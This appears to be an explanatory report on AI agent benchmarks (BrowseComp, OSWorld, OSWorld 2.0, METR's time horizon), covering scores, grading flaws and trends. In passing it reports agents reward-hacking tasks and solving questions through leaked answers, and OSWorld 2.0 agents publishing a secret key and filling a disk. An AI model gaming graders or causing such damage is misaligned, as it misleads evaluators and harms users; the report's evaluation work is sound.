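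Scores have risen quickly. GPT-5.2 answered 65.8% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 82.7%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 91.5% for the new model and 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, so the benchmark is close to saturation.

A score also depends on how much searching the developer allows. Claude Opus 5 could use up to ten million tokens. Steel.dev lists 88.0% for a single Claude Mythos 5 agent and 93.3% for a group of them working together. The way an agent clears its memory can also affect its score. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 69.0% with one method and 78.6% with another.

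*Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) points out that BrowseComp's questions and answers increasingly appear in papers, leaderboards and logs. An agent searching the live web can therefore come across an answer. OpenAI blocks sites known to contain answers, and warns that its scores for different models also reflect changes in its search system and in the internet.

Leaks don't necessarily affect the score much. According to the *Claude Opus 4.6 system card*, Anthropic found 11 questions in one set of runs that the model had solved in unintended ways. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still answered 8 correctly, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

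BrowseComp-Plus provides a repeatable test by using 830 of the questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, as *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) describes. The collection is far smaller than the web, so the search is less realistic.

Neither version tests whether an agent can act safely, because mistakes in a search are easy to undo. A high score is good evidence that an agent searches persistently, but it gives little reason to trust the agent with a payment form.

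WebArena includes tasks that require agents to make changes, but its graders mostly check whether the requested change happened, not what else the agent did. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2026) finds that none of the earlier web benchmarks it compares, including WebArena, tests whether agents follow an organisation's rules while completing a task. An earlier version of the paper warns that an agent could invent an email address or delete the wrong record and still score highly.

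## OSWorld: operating a desktop computer

OSWorld extends this kind of test from the browser to the whole desktop. The agent gets a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running Ubuntu Linux and has to do small jobs in ordinary programs such as a spreadsheet or an image editor. The best score has risen from about 12% in 2024 to about 90%, above the human score of 72%. But the human testers were students who had never used the software, and most of the jobs take only a few minutes.

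### Tasks, actions and grading

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 369 tasks, most of them taken from forums, tutorials, video courses and older benchmarks. The tasks involve eight applications, including Chrome, the LibreOffice suite and the image editor GIMP, as well as system tools such as the file manager. About a quarter of the tasks need more than one application. Thirty are impossible, for example because the user wants a feature that the program doesn't have, and the agent should report that the task can't be done.

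The agent can receive a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both. It acts by writing short Python commands, such as `click(300, 540)`, that move the mouse and press keys. An agent that works from screenshots has to find a button's coordinates itself, without the numbered outline that WebArena provides.

One task asks the agent to give the first two paragraphs of a document double line spacing. A successful attempt could go like this:

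1. A script starts the virtual machine, copies the document onto it and opens it in LibreOffice Writer.
2. The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot, and clicks at the start of the first paragraph.
3. It holds down Shift and clicks at the end of the second paragraph, which selects everything in between.
4. It presses Ctrl+2, Writer's shortcut for double spacing, and declares the task finished.
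5. A second script saves the document, copies it out of the virtual machine and compares it with a reference file.

The grader checks only the finished document, so an agent that used the menus or a Python script could pass too. Even on this simple task, though, the grader could reject correct work. The empty line between the two paragraphs also becomes double-spaced if the agent selects both at once, but not if it formats them one at a time. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong research group that maintains OSWorld, gives this example in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025).

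### From 12% to about 90%

The best model in the 2024 experiments, GPT-4, completed 12.24% of the tasks using the accessibility tree without screenshots. No model scored above 5.8% using screenshots alone. The agents could take at most 15 steps per task, which Xie and colleagues considered enough in most cases.

In July 2025, XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the benchmark. About ten people had spent two months fixing some 300 reported problems. Many developers had been testing on their own altered copies of OSWorld, so XLANG Lab also offered to run agents itself and publish the results. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces them:

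| Date | System | Score | Step limit | Attempts per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8% | 150 | 1 |
| October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 69.9% | 100 | 10 |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6% | 100 | 10 |
| February 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 100 | 1 |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% | 100 | 1 |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | 100 | 1 |

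Agent S3 was the first to pass the human score of 72.36%, in December 2025, but it made ten attempts at each task and chose among them. Agent S3 with Opus 4.5 averaged 66.0% in a single attempt. In February 2026, HIPPO Agent became the first system on the list to beat the human score in one attempt. In March, OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4, which Future Humanism (2026) calls the first general-purpose model to pass the human score. By August, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% without an elaborate scaffold.

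Every system on the list that beat the human score could take up to 100 steps. Raising the limit from 15 steps to 50 increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 42.9% to 58.1%, and raising it to 100 increased the score to 62.9%. The best result with a limit of 50 steps or fewer is 65.8%, but the list has no results for the newest models at those limits.

The scores developers report for their own models also depend on the scaffold. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic first reported 79.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, then 85.4% after revising the scaffold.

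*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent scores, 91.6% for both GPT-6 Astra and the much cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash. It used 50 tasks chosen to represent the benchmark and gave partial credit, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

### Who the human testers were

Xie and colleagues tested computer science students who had basic computer skills but hadn't seen the tasks or used the software before. The students took a median of 112 seconds per task, and some tasks took 15 minutes or more. In a review of the benchmark, Epoch AI suspects that the students spent much of their time on the longer tasks learning unfamiliar programs such as GIMP. Someone who uses the software every day would presumably be faster and make fewer mistakes.

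The students also attempted the original tasks, including the faulty ones. After repairing the tasks, XLANG Lab kept the students' 2024 score as the human benchmark, although people would probably do better on the repaired tasks. The agents that outscored the students therefore had a somewhat fairer test.

Human scores also vary between groups. People completed 88% of the 100 WebArena tasks that Xie and colleagues gave them, compared with 78% of a different sample of tasks in WebArena's own study.

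OSWorld leaves out much of what an office worker does, so even a perfect score would not show that an agent could do the whole job. Most OSWorld tasks are small parts of a larger activity, such as adding page numbers to a report that someone else has planned and written. The agent also has to guess what an unclear request means, because it cannot ask a colleague.

### What the tasks measure

Epoch AI inspected every task when the best scores were close to 70%. It counted 361 tasks, leaving out eight that need Google Drive, as most evaluations do. The median task takes six steps, counting each click, text entry or keyboard command as one step. One six-step task is to colour the background layer of an image green. About 12% of tasks need more than 20 steps, and 5% need more than 50. In one 104-step task, the agent marks multiple-choice exams and enters the results in a spreadsheet.

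Many of OSWorld's tasks require little use of the graphical interface. An agent can do about 15% of the tasks entirely from a terminal, including one that asks it to force-quit a frozen program. In another 30%, it can replace much of the mouse work with terminal commands and Python scripts. One such task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it, which takes a lot of clicking by hand but only a short script to automate.

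Epoch AI noted that agents with tools for running code scored considerably higher on the OSWorld leaderboard. A higher score could therefore come from better programming rather than better use of a screen. A user who only wants a spreadsheet filled in won't mind which method the agent used, but programming may not help with software that scripts can't control.

Epoch AI also found many instructions ambiguous. In one task, the agent must align "the first textbox" on three slides to the right, centre and left. The instruction could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides the box belongs to a group. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers thought the task was hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended answer.

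The reviewers reasoned that ambiguity can affect at most 28% of tasks, since the students completed 72%. But the students may have guessed correctly on some unclear tasks, so this limit applies only to ambiguities that made them fail.

About 10% of the tasks had serious errors, which could lower or raise scores. One task about hiring a car in Boston specifies only the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the grader also requires a pick-up and return time of noon. Another task is to zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet shown at 260%, but the grader would accept an unreadable 10%. If a tenth of the tasks are still faulty, agents that score about 90% may have little room left to improve.

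About another 10% of the tasks rely on live websites. One grader checks for specific elements in the code of a TripAdvisor page, so a redesign of the site could make the task impossible. XLANG Lab encountered several such problems, including sites that blocked agents as bots and a speed-testing site that removed the export button a task required. The lab replaced some sites, updated graders and marked the tasks most likely to change.

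These repairs make it harder to compare scores over time. XLANG Lab says it mainly changed the graders and edited instructions only when necessary, but Epoch AI found that the July 2025 update affected most of the instructions. XLANG Lab later changed about 10% of them again. Some of the improvement in scores may therefore come from clearer or fairer tasks.

### Steps, delay and cost

A success rate also doesn't measure how long the agent took. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) report in *OSWorld-Human* that an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which they estimate would take a person under 30 seconds.

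One study timed two leading open-source agents on 39 tasks to measure how long each part of their work took. In one of them, Agent S2, the language model's planning and checking took 76% to 96% of the time, depending on the application. Taking screenshots and clicking took only a few per cent. Later steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the agent sent the model its whole history at every step.

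Two graduate students also wrote down the fewest actions they thought a person would need for each of the 369 tasks. They grouped actions that a person could perform without looking at the screen again. In the double-spacing example, the two clicks and the keyboard shortcut form one group. Spreadsheet tasks averaged 13.2 single actions but only 4.5 groups, so an agent that plans several actions at once could save a lot of time.

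Abhyankar and colleagues combine success and efficiency in a *weighted efficiency score*:

WES = E × (1 − F / S)

E is the average, over all tasks, of the human's steps divided by the agent's steps, with failed tasks counted as zero. F is the average number of steps the agent took on failed tasks, and S is the step limit, so the second factor penalises agents that take many steps before failing.

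Suppose an agent attempts four tasks with a limit of 50 steps. It completes two, in 10 and 20 steps, and fails the others after 30 and 50 steps. A person would need five steps for each of the completed tasks. E is (0.5 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.1875, and the penalty factor is 1 − 40 / 50 = 0.2. Multiplying these gives a WES of 3.75%, although the agent completed half the tasks.

The best of the 16 agents they compared had a success rate of 41.4% and a WES of 15.6%, or 9.6% when they counted groups of actions instead of single ones. They conclude that even the best agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. They got those figures by dividing the success rate by the two WES values, which include the penalty for failures, so the real multiples were probably smaller. In the invented example, the same division gives 13, even though the successful attempts took only two and four times as many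 steps as necessary.

Agents have become much faster since then. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% at a low reasoning setting. It averaged 90 seconds and 5.9 rounds of actions per task, with several actions in some rounds. Its average time was roughly the same as the students' median of 112 seconds, although the two figures cover different sets of tasks.

Agents with the same score can still be very different to use. All four of these set-ups scored 91.6%:

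| Agent | Time per task | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 127 seconds | $0.11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium reasoning | 250 seconds | About $0.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra, very high reasoning | 127 seconds | $0.71 |
| GPT-6 Astra, very high reasoning, one action at a time | 183 seconds | – |

The first of these would save a lot of money for a company with thousands of simple jobs. Kimi K3 also matched one of GPT-6 Astra's scores but took 4.4 times as long.

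More reasoning doesn't always make an agent slower. When Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older model, went from low to medium reasoning, its time per task fell from 492 seconds to 268 and its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. At the low setting, it often repeated actions that had already failed.

The tie between Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra also disappears on harder tasks. On 52 tasks from OSWorld's successor, the first set-up in the table scored 35.3% and the third scored 76.9%.

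### OSWorld 2.0: office work that takes hours

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, introduces 108 much longer tasks. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the original. The agent works with desktop programs and 31 specially built websites, including ones for email, banking and team chat, so the tasks depend less on live websites.

In one task, the agent must file an expense claim. It has to read the company's guidelines, find receipts in the email inbox, match them to bank charges and take the employee's details from an earlier report. While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should include. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, whose role is played by a language model that knows only certain facts.

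The grader checks an average of 27 points per task in the final state. The *partial score* gives credit for each correct point, and the *completion rate* counts only tasks in which every point is correct. Coded checks provide almost 90% of the marks, and a language model provides the rest.

The best agent in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, at about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 cost about $26 per task and had nearly as high a partial score, 49.5%, but completed only 13.0% of the tasks.

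Agents typically failed because they forgot a requirement, missed a message, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check the result. Longer tasks were harder. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes, while none of the models compared completed any over 163 minutes. Agents also caused damage. One published a secret access key with a project's code, and another filled the computer's disk.

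Scores have risen quickly since June. Steel.dev lists both measures for several newer models:

| Model | Partial score | Completion rate | Who ran the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

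The gap between the two measures would be even larger if the mistakes were spread evenly across the tasks. If an agent had an independent 77.9% chance of getting each of 27 points right, it would complete about 0.1% of the tasks.

The latest partial scores are higher still. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 89.3% for that model, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon on the OSWorld 2.1 tasks that work without internet access. On the same tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 79.5%, compared with the 72.6% OpenAI had reported on the offline tasks in version 2.0. The new version or a different set-up may therefore account for several points of the recent rise. Anthropic's comparison doesn't include completion rates.

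Agents may already be faster than people on these tasks. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and a human median of about 1.6 hours. A person may still have to find and correct the agent's mistakes, which would use up some of the time saved.

The tasks are more realistic than OSWorld's, but few came directly from professionals. XLANG Lab's trained annotators created about 90% of them after learning the work from tutorials, documentation and online discussions. The lab also interviewed practitioners, but found this too expensive on a large scale.

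GPT-6 Astra has already scored above 90% on two other desktop benchmarks from 2026, according to Aggarwal and colleagues. MyPCBench tests agents on personal tasks on a computer filled with one user's data, and CUA-World tests them on longer tasks in a range of programs. Both use AI models as graders.

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, leaves more room for improvement. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra first on version 1.1, with a pass rate of 47.5%, compared with 46.9% for Claude Fable 5.2. Agents can also use a command line and connect directly to other software. Only 34% of the public tasks in the original version mainly involve graphical programs.

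## METR's time horizon: measuring task length in human working time

Success rates from benchmarks of different difficulty are hard to compare. METR's *time horizon* accounts for difficulty by measuring task length in human working time. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts a given success rate, usually 50%.

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, crediting an earlier proposal by Ngo to express AI ability in human time. They wanted a scale that could compare models as far apart as GPT-2 (2019) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), which ordinary benchmarks can't do because they saturate too quickly. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the results, METR gives a reason for using task length: agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions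 together than with the knowledge or skill needed for any single step.

### Timing people on the tasks

The original suite has 170 tasks from three collections:

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps from a software developer's work |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Varied software tasks |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Machine-learning research engineering |

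One of the shortest tasks is to pick out the shell script from a list of four file names, which takes a person 3 seconds. In a 56-minute task, the agent writes a script to convert data from one format to another, after working out the conversion from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics chip.

To measure how long the tasks take people, METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them. The professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average and generally worked from the same instructions as the agents. METR asked them to finish as quickly as possible. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

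A task's human time is the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. The ordinary average would be 2.33 hours. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person, which helps when a task has only a few successful attempts.

METR's task lengths are only approximate measures of human working time. Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and METR leaves out the time spent on failed attempts. No one had completed 21 of the HCAST tasks under timed conditions, so researchers estimated those times. The RE-Bench tasks all count as eight hours because METR fixed the length in advance.

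### Running the agents

METR runs each agent on the same tasks several times, with about eight attempts per task in the original study and six now. Before the main runs, it tests scaffolds on a small separate set of tasks, chooses a suitable scaffold and fixes any spurious failures. Each attempt has a token limit and a time limit.

METR then counts every attempt as a success or a failure. Many tasks have only those two outcomes. Others have a continuous score, such as how much faster a program runs, so METR sets a threshold that represents human performance. For an HCAST task, the threshold is the target that the human testers were also trying to reach. For a RE-Bench task, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

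METR also looks for reward hacking. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious attempts, and several people review them and change the grades where necessary. This is one reason an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs should take only about a day.

### From attempts to a horizon

The final step is to fit a curve that relates the agent's success to the tasks' human times. METR uses a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians commonly use for outcomes with two possible values:

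p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log<sub>2</sub> h − log<sub>2</sub> t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the task's human time. METR fits h and b separately to each agent's successes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope b determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

The curve uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one minute to two counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from one hour to two. This is a reasonable first approximation, since the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate across the original suite. But the fit isn't perfect, and success drops abruptly between the SWAA tasks and the HCAST tasks that take over a minute. Fithian (2026) proposes a more flexible curve in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

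METR groups tasks that are close variants of one another into families. To keep a few large families from dominating the result, it weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Each task in a family of four therefore counts half as much as a task with no close variants, and the whole family counts twice as much as that single task.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. These two figures determine the whole curve.

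At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so the term b(log<sub>2</sub> h − log<sub>2</sub> t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is about 1.386. The 50% horizon is eight times the 80% horizon, and log<sub>2</sub> 8 is 3. The slope b is therefore 1.386 / 3, or about 0.46. The formula then gives a prediction for a task of any length:

| Human time | Predicted success |
| --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 93% |
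| 1 hour | 84% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 68% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 28% |

For the one-hour task, log<sub>2</sub> 12 − log<sub>2</sub> 1 is 3.58. Multiplying by 0.46 gives 1.66, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1.66)) is 0.84.

The curve is quite flat. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by only about 1.6, so the agent still completes more than a quarter of tasks four times as long as its horizon. It also fails about one in six tasks that take a person an hour. The 80% horizon is more useful than the 50% one to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

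The same curve puts this agent's 99% horizon at about 44 seconds, but that estimate is unreliable. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. At a 99% success rate, a few broken tasks could also account for most of the failures.

The two horizons can also differ widely for real models. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, nearly eleven times shorter. The 80% horizon was about the same as for older models, so anyone who needed reliable results would have seen little progress in that release.

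### Common misreadings

People often confuse the horizon with the agent's running time, which METR doesn't publish because it depends so much on the company serving the model. Running all night doesn't show that an agent has a long horizon, since it could have been stuck in a loop.

The people METR timed were skilled, but they were new to the code and had no colleagues to ask. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows a project can be far quicker, so the horizon is not the length of job that an agent can take over from an employee.

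Kwa and colleagues measured this difference on a small set of changes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratios held for a job that takes a contractor five hours, a maintainer would need between 17 minutes and an hour. An agent with a five-hour horizon would therefore save the maintainer much less than five hours, even when it succeeded.

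The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can grade. Nearly all of them are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent can do half of all two-hour tasks in an office. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

The long tasks METR has in mind are ones like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Many separate small tasks, such as METR's thousand mathematics problems, don't count as one long task.

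An agent's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR checked this for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always passed about a third and always failed about a third. Its results varied between attempts only on the remaining third.

This affects how much it helps to run the agent again after a failure. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, a second attempt would raise the chance of at least one success from 50% to 75%. If only the middle third of tasks had 50% odds, a second attempt would raise it to about 58%.

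### From two seconds to two hours

METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against the model's release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days).

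GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds, while OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. This is a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly twelve doublings in a little over six years. The 80% horizons were shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. o3 was clearly above the exponential trend, which suggested that progress might already have sped up.

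To see what had improved, the researchers read a sample of failed attempts by an older version of GPT-4 and by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In 12 of its 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating actions that didn't work, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 of GPT-4's. The comparison is a little unfair to o1, because it passed more of the easy tasks, so its failures were on harder ones.

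The doubling time is more certain than any single horizon. To calculate confidence intervals, METR resamples its data 10,000 times, drawing task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the horizons and the trend each time. The same tasks tend to be hard for different models, so a sample with many hard tasks lowers all their horizons together, which moves the trend line down without changing its slope much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also finds that the doubling times are more robust than the horizons.

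Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend to a horizon of one month (167 working hours). They expected AI to reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031, but warned that the trend could change or fail to carry over to real work.

### Time Horizon 1.1

By the end of 2025, the suite had too few long tasks to measure the best models well. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, but the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes (about 21 hours). According to The Decoder, METR thought the upper limit was probably noise from too little data.

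In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 HCAST tasks to the suite that had since passed METR's quality checks, removed 15 tasks and revised 53. METR generally removed or revised tasks because the description was confusing, the grader had errors or agents could easily reward-hack them.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
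| Of these, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't re-test models from before 2023, so the 196-day figure for the new version uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The two long-run figures therefore agree partly because they share those estimates.

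These doubling times imply very different growth rates. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, compared with about 7-fold at 131 days and about 17-fold at 89 days. The choice of starting year therefore greatly affects forecasts based on the trend. The shorter doubling times since 2023 and 2024 support the idea that progress has accelerated, but they are estimated from fewer models.

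New tasks alone also changed the measured pace. The new suite lowered the estimates for the oldest models that METR re-tested and raised those for the newest, which made the line steeper:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | 95% interval in version 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
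| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

GPT-5's time horizon rose 55% on the new set of tasks, although the model hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. A horizon depends on the tasks as well as the agent, so comparing figures from different versions of the task set can overstate or understate progress.

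METR also moved its tests to Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and checked whether this affected the results. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in METR's previous framework. On the new tasks, the difference nearly disappeared: o3's time horizon was 116 minutes in the previous framework and 119 in Inspect. So most of the changes in the table come from the tasks and from random variation between runs.

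### Running out of long tasks

The larger suite was adequate for only a few months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, progress from the bottom of that interval to the top would take about 16 months. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

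The interval is so wide because the suite has very few tasks longer than the agent's horizon. To find where the curve falls to 50% success, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, and most of these should be that long. One or two extra successes on the long tasks can move the 50% point by many hours, and METR has mostly estimated how long those tasks take humans instead of measuring it.

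The details of the fit also affect the measured time horizon. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had affected its published measurements. The mistake was in the regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes when there is little data.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over three hours. It also added a warning to its chart: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The human times count only time spent on the task, so 16 hours is two working days.

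The warning means that METR could still tell that the best model was better than its predecessors, but no longer by how much. METR had also published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5 when it last listed the missing models, and it advises against treating its chart as a complete list of the most capable models.

### The update of November 2026

METR released a new version of the chart on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a post on public models' ability to do work that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. METR treats some of the open-ended tasks as a separate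 test of judgement, and models did much worse on those.

Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) attributes both figures to the technology publication The Information.

A working week is about 40 hours, well above the level at which the old suite became unreliable. The longer tasks should make a horizon of that length easier to measure, but timing people remains a problem. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1, and paying several professionals to spend a week or more on each new task would be far more expensive. If a task's estimated time is twice the true one, an agent that completes it looks more capable than it is.

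The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between version 1.1's figures of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It also roughly matches the individual estimates, which rose from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February to about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September. That is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. However, the two estimates come from different suites, and the first is very uncertain.

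So the update gives no clear sign of further acceleration. The original chart showed a doubling about every seven months, but Newsroom America and Faisal both say it showed one about every four, which could leave readers thinking that the pace has hardly changed since then. Four months is close to the rate since 2023 that METR published in January 2026.

Progress has still been faster than METR's researchers expected. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, she considered her software engineering forecasts much too conservative.

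If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours in September 2026, it would reach the 167-hour working month in about seven and a half months, in spring 2027. That would be roughly a year before the earliest date in the range that Kwa and colleagues extrapolated. The agent would still fail half the time on tasks of that length, and the tasks would be self-contained, checkable work that takes someone new to the project a month.

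## How firm time-horizon estimates are and how they vary between benchmarks

METR's chart is based on software and research tasks, so its steep rise could be specific to those tasks. METR has checked this by applying its method to other benchmarks, and several people have reanalysed its data. Time horizons grew in nearly every case, but they were far shorter for computer-use agents than for coding agents. The estimate in hours for any one model is also quite uncertain.

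### Other benchmarks in human time

METR first compared time horizons on its own tasks with those on SWE-bench Verified, using annotators' estimates of how long each bug would take to fix. The horizon doubled in under three months on SWE-bench Verified and in about seven months on METR's tasks. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) later covered nine benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some estimate of how long the tasks take humans.

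Many of these scores are just an overall percentage, which can't determine both the horizon and the slope of the curve. In those cases METR fixed the slope at 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and searched for the horizon h that would produce the agent's score s across the N tasks:

s = (1/N) Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6(log<sub>2</sub> h − log<sub>2</sub> t<sub>i</sub>)))

On METR's tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the full method, and usually within 25%. It was less accurate on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems where success rates fall much faster as problems get longer. OpenAI's o4-mini scored high there, and the shortcut gave it a far longer horizon than the detailed results support.

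| Benchmark | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's own suite | About 100 minutes | About 4 months since 2024 |
| SWE-bench Verified | About 50 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Under 3 months |
| Science questions, maths contests and LiveCodeBench | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| WebArena and OSWorld | Roughly 1 to 3 minutes | Similar to the others |
| Tesla's self-driving software | – | About 20 months |

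METR gives the computer-use horizons only as a ratio, 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. The minutes in the table are that ratio applied to a horizon of 100 minutes. The SWE-bench figure comes from METR's later study of whether maintainers would merge the patches.

The annotators' guesses probably explain the steep trend on SWE-bench Verified. METR's engineers took far longer than estimated to fix three of the four supposedly quick bugs they timed. If the guesses are too low mainly for easy bugs, they make the early models' horizons too short and leave the later ones about right. Suppose the leading model's true horizon grows from 20 minutes to an hour in a year, doubling every seven and a half months. If annotators had labelled the 20-minute bugs as five-minute ones, the horizon would appear to double every three and a half months.

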